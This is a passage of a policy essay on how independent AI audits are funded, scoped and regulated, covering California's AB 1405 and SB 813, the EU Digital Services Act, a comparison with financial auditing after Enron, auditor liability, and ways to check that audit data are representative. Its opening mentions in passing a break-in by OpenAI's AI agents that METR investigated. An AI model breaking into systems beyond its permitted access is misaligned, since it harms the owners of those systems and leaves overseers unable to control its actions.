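An auditor can depend on a company without charging it a fee. When the research group METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The model that helped with the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's inquiry was about security, but an outsider who sent a language model hundreds of thousands of CVs to test it for bias would face a similar bill.

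The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to limit this dependence for the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. These rules remove some of the auditor's incentives to favor the platform, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

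### When the client sets the scope

A company can also influence an audit by choosing what the auditor examines. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments, publicised an outside audit as evidence that its products were fair. Alex Engler, then at Brookings, objected that the audit covered only one use, hiring people early in their careers. It did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked.

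Publicity about an audit can mislead even when the auditor's findings are correct. The inspection of seven pymetrics models, for example, could not show how real applicants would fare in the company's other positions. An audit report should state on its first page which product, version, jobs and groups it covers, and who chose them. It should also record anything the client refused to let the auditor examine.

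Legislators can set the scope of an audit in law, as New York City did for the ratios it requires. This prevents a company from picking its best product or metric, but it gives an employer little reason to pay for tests the law leaves out, such as those for bias by age or disability.

### California's laws on auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

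Registered auditors must not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the law's independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board would investigate complaints about them.

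The second law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 but gives the state until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a designated organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor the amount can depend on the result. The organisation must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. The state must develop procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or keep poor records.

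SB 813 does not require any company to have its AI audited. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presents it mainly as a safety law for powerful models. But its definition of a covered audit also includes any assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a bias audit that checks compliance with California's employment rules could plausibly count.

Business groups thought a register was premature. At a legislative hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that AI auditing has no objective standards, so a register could lend credibility to poor work. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied with a comparison to business accounts, which people trust because registered outsiders check them. For bias audits, Bennett's objection is currently the stronger one, because a register can be used to confirm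 who an auditor is and expose some conflicts of interest, but not to determine whether 0.76 is acceptable or which groups to compare.

International standards fill only part of this gap. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to that standard. A company could earn a certificate for well-run procedures even if its software produced a large disparity. It could also follow NIST's framework and have the same disparity.

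### How financial audits differ

Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment by the client does not by itself make an audit worthless. The table compares a financial audit of a US public company with a typical AI bias audit.

| | Financial audit | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The company |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | Usually management |
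| What the auditor checks against | Detailed accounting standards | A metric and limit that vary between audits |
| Access to records | A condition of a clean report | Whatever the contract allows |
| Who inspects the auditor's work | A national oversight board | Usually nobody |

Many of the protections in the middle column are fairly recent. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the energy company and approved accounts that hid huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the oversight board, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and required them to replace the partner in charge every five years. An audit firm must also wait a year before auditing a public company if a member of its audit team for that company has become the company's chief executive or finance chief. California's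 new law has no such waiting period.

Copying these rules for bias audits would be easier than copying the accounting standards behind them. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on how to value a building or record a sale. Bias auditors disagree about which metric applies, and more experience won't necessarily resolve the disagreements that are about values. A standard could still settle narrower matters, such as how to handle applicants of unknown race or when a group is too small to report.

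### When an auditor gets it wrong

If an auditor carelessly approves a biased screener, the employer may be able to sue for breach of contract. Rejected applicants have no contract with the auditor, and whether they could recover anything is largely untested. Financial auditors long had similar protection. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on negligently audited accounts could not sue the accountants for negligence. Investors gained a stronger claim two years later, when Congress made auditors liable for false statements in accounts they certify for a public share offering.

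Greater liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but it could also drive small firms and universities out of auditing or lead auditors to hedge every finding. One compromise would make auditors liable for failing to follow a published procedure, but not for every disparity they miss. That would require a procedure detailed enough for a court to apply.

An audit doesn't transfer the client's liability. Under SB 813, an audit that follows one of the state's identified standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI. A company that had a clean report and ignored later complaints could still lose.

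### Checking that the evidence is representative

A company may show an auditor behaviour that does not represent how its system normally works. Independence rules do little about this, because an honest auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from unrepresentative evidence. The main safeguard is for the auditor to get some of the data from a source the company did not prepare for the audit.

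For a hiring tool, the auditor could randomly sample the automatic emails that confirm each application and check that each recipient appears in the file the company supplied. If 5% of applications are missing from the file, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing application (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor can then ask why applications are missing and whether most come from one group. Applicants can also donate their own records.

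The auditor should choose the period that the data cover, and do so after it has ended. The auditor can also submit the same test CVs twice, once through the audit arrangement and once through an ordinary customer's account. If software that should give each CV a fixed score gives different scores, the auditor may have been testing a different version or different settings from those the customer uses. A language model's answers vary anyway, so the auditor would need to compare averages over many CVs.

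Colorado will require suppliers to keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years. An auditor with access to these records could confirm that the version tested was the one that made the decisions.
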